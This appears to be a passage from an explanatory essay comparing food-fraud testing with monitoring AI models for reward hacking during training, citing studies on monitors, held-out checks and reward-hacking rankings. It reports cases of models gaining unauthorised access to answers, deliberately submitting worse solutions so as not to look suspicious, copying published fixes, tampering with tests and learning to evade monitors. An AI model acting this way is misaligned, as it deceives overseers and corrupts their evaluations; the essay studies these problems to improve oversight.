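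Models can also adapt to how people will probably interpret a test result. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A dishonest honey trader might avoid results that look too good for the same reason.

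### A monitor that changes during training

Developers should sometimes train against a monitor, although the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. The best example comes from *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026). The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, was training a coding model to repair real software. A repair scored well if it passed the tests, so the model could earn a good score by finding the official repair instead of working one out.

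The team had already blocked some obvious shortcuts, for instance by removing later repairs from each project's stored history. This changed which shortcuts worked. Overall, 60% of attempts passed the tests. Attempts that tampered with the testing software passed only 41% of the time, so training was unlikely to favour them. Attempts that retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time. They made up only 4% of attempts, but training tends to spread shortcuts that succeed more often than ordinary work.

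The team therefore added a monitor that read the record of each attempt, including the commands, the files opened and any internet use. Training penalised attempts that matched a list of known shortcuts. An AI reviewer regularly examined a sample of recent attempts, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or set off the monitor. When a new shortcut kept recurring, the team added it to the list and continued training.

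The table shows the average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result of the attempt | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, but apparently honest passes rose by much more. A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would therefore have chosen the worse model. Penalising shortcuts seems to have pushed the model to learn to do the work.

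However, "no shortcut detected" means only that the same monitor found nothing. Some of the 60.5% could be shortcuts the model learned to disguise during training. A second monitor not used in training would have made the result more convincing.

Much of the improvement seems real. An agent has to fetch a published repair to copy it, and software records the request, so copying is much harder to hide than an intention, which the agent can leave out of its written reasoning. The team also kept updating its list, which gave new shortcuts less time to spread. This resembles the revision of the olive oil limits, except that the team made each revision within a single training run.

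The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed score will remain effective as models improve, so checks must develop with them. The team builds such checks and may have an interest in that conclusion, but its results support it. Another of its experiments suggests that some kinds of check stay effective longer than others. When an AI judge scored websites from their code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the working site did not reward length in this way.

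### Speed, secrecy and new tests

Sixteen years passed between the two olive oil limits. A fraudster has to find a new method, buy equipment or ingredients and risk a shipment to learn whether it works, although a private laboratory can speed this up. A model in training receives a score after every attempt. In the experiment with the 553 responses, the monitors flagged nothing after 720 training steps. An annual review of tests might be reasonable for olive oil but would be far too slow for a model in training.

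Secrecy also works differently for food regulators, who have to publish legal limits because honest producers need to know what to comply with and must be able to contest a result. They can still keep some things private, such as which loads they will test or which extra screening methods they will use.

Hiding a monitor's design from a model protects the monitor only as long as its results stay out of training. If the results affect the model's score, training makes the cheating attempts that the monitor misses more common, even if the model never sees a description of the monitor.

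Published descriptions of checks may also affect how models respond to them. The copies of o3 changed their behaviour after training on documents about graders, and future models will probably train on papers and articles about today's checks. The researchers used large sets of documents written for the purpose, so an ordinary article should have a much weaker effect. But keeping every method secret would prevent outside researchers from finding its faults.

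A public ranking launched in December 2026 shows the difficulty. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the AI security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in it in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were 50.9% and 62.8%.

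The differences are large, and independent measurements are more useful than developers' own. The low rates may reflect real progress in training, but they may also partly reflect models that recognise tests, as AISI found with an earlier version of Astra. Now that the ranking is public, developers have a reason to reduce cheating, but also to concentrate on the kinds of task it covers. Low rates in later editions will be more persuasive if Gray Swan adds scenarios that developers have not seen.

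Changing tests regularly helps against cheats who have adapted to a particular one, but IFST describes a compromise between developing a food test quickly and validating it thoroughly. Without thorough validation, a food test may flag genuine honey, and an AI monitor may penalise honest work. In training, those false positives would teach the model to avoid good methods.

New tests may also favour a more general kind of cheating. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for predicting which traits become more common in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many settings, such as seeking reward. If so, rotating the graders could discourage tricks that work on only one grader but encourage an AI to work out what each grader rewards.

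Old records can make up for some of the delay. Certain laboratory instruments record everything they detect, so analysts can recheck old data when they learn about a new adulterant. Developers can also search old transcripts for a newly discovered shortcut. The search can show when the cheating began and which versions of the model learned it, though it doesn't undo the training.

### Keeping some checks out of training

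One response is to train the model with some checks and reserve others for finding out whether the training worked. This rule follows from the experiments above, since a monitor no longer provides a warning once the model has learned not to trigger it. Google, for example, decided not to penalise written reasoning, giving up one way of discouraging bad intentions so that it could still see them.

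Withholding a monitor from training can considerably reduce how often a model passes honestly. Without their monitor in training, the Qwen Team's model would have passed honestly, as far as anyone could tell, on 40% of problems instead of 61%. A developer who withholds her best monitor may end up with a model that cheats more, though she can reliably measure its cheating. She would do better to train with one monitor and withhold another that uses different evidence. For example, the first might read the agent's commands and the second its internal activity. But she then has to build and maintain two good monitors, and a competitor may be tempted to use both for training.

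The rule is also easy to break without noticing. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and tests each with a monitor kept out of training. Eighteen versions cheat and are caught. Of the other two, one is honest and one cheats in a way the monitor misses. If she releases one of these two, there is a 50% chance that it cheats, even though the monitor caught 18 of the 19 cheating versions. Using the monitor to choose between versions has much the same effect as training against it, only more slowly.

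She still has to respond when a withheld monitor raises an alarm. Penalising the flagged behaviour would bring the monitor into training. A safer response is to find and remove what made the cheating possible, as the Qwen Team did when it deleted later repairs from the projects' histories. This takes longer than adding a penalty, and it works only when the cause is a loophole that somebody can close. If the model cheats because honest work rarely succeeds, she may have to give it easier tasks or accept that it is not ready for the hard ones.
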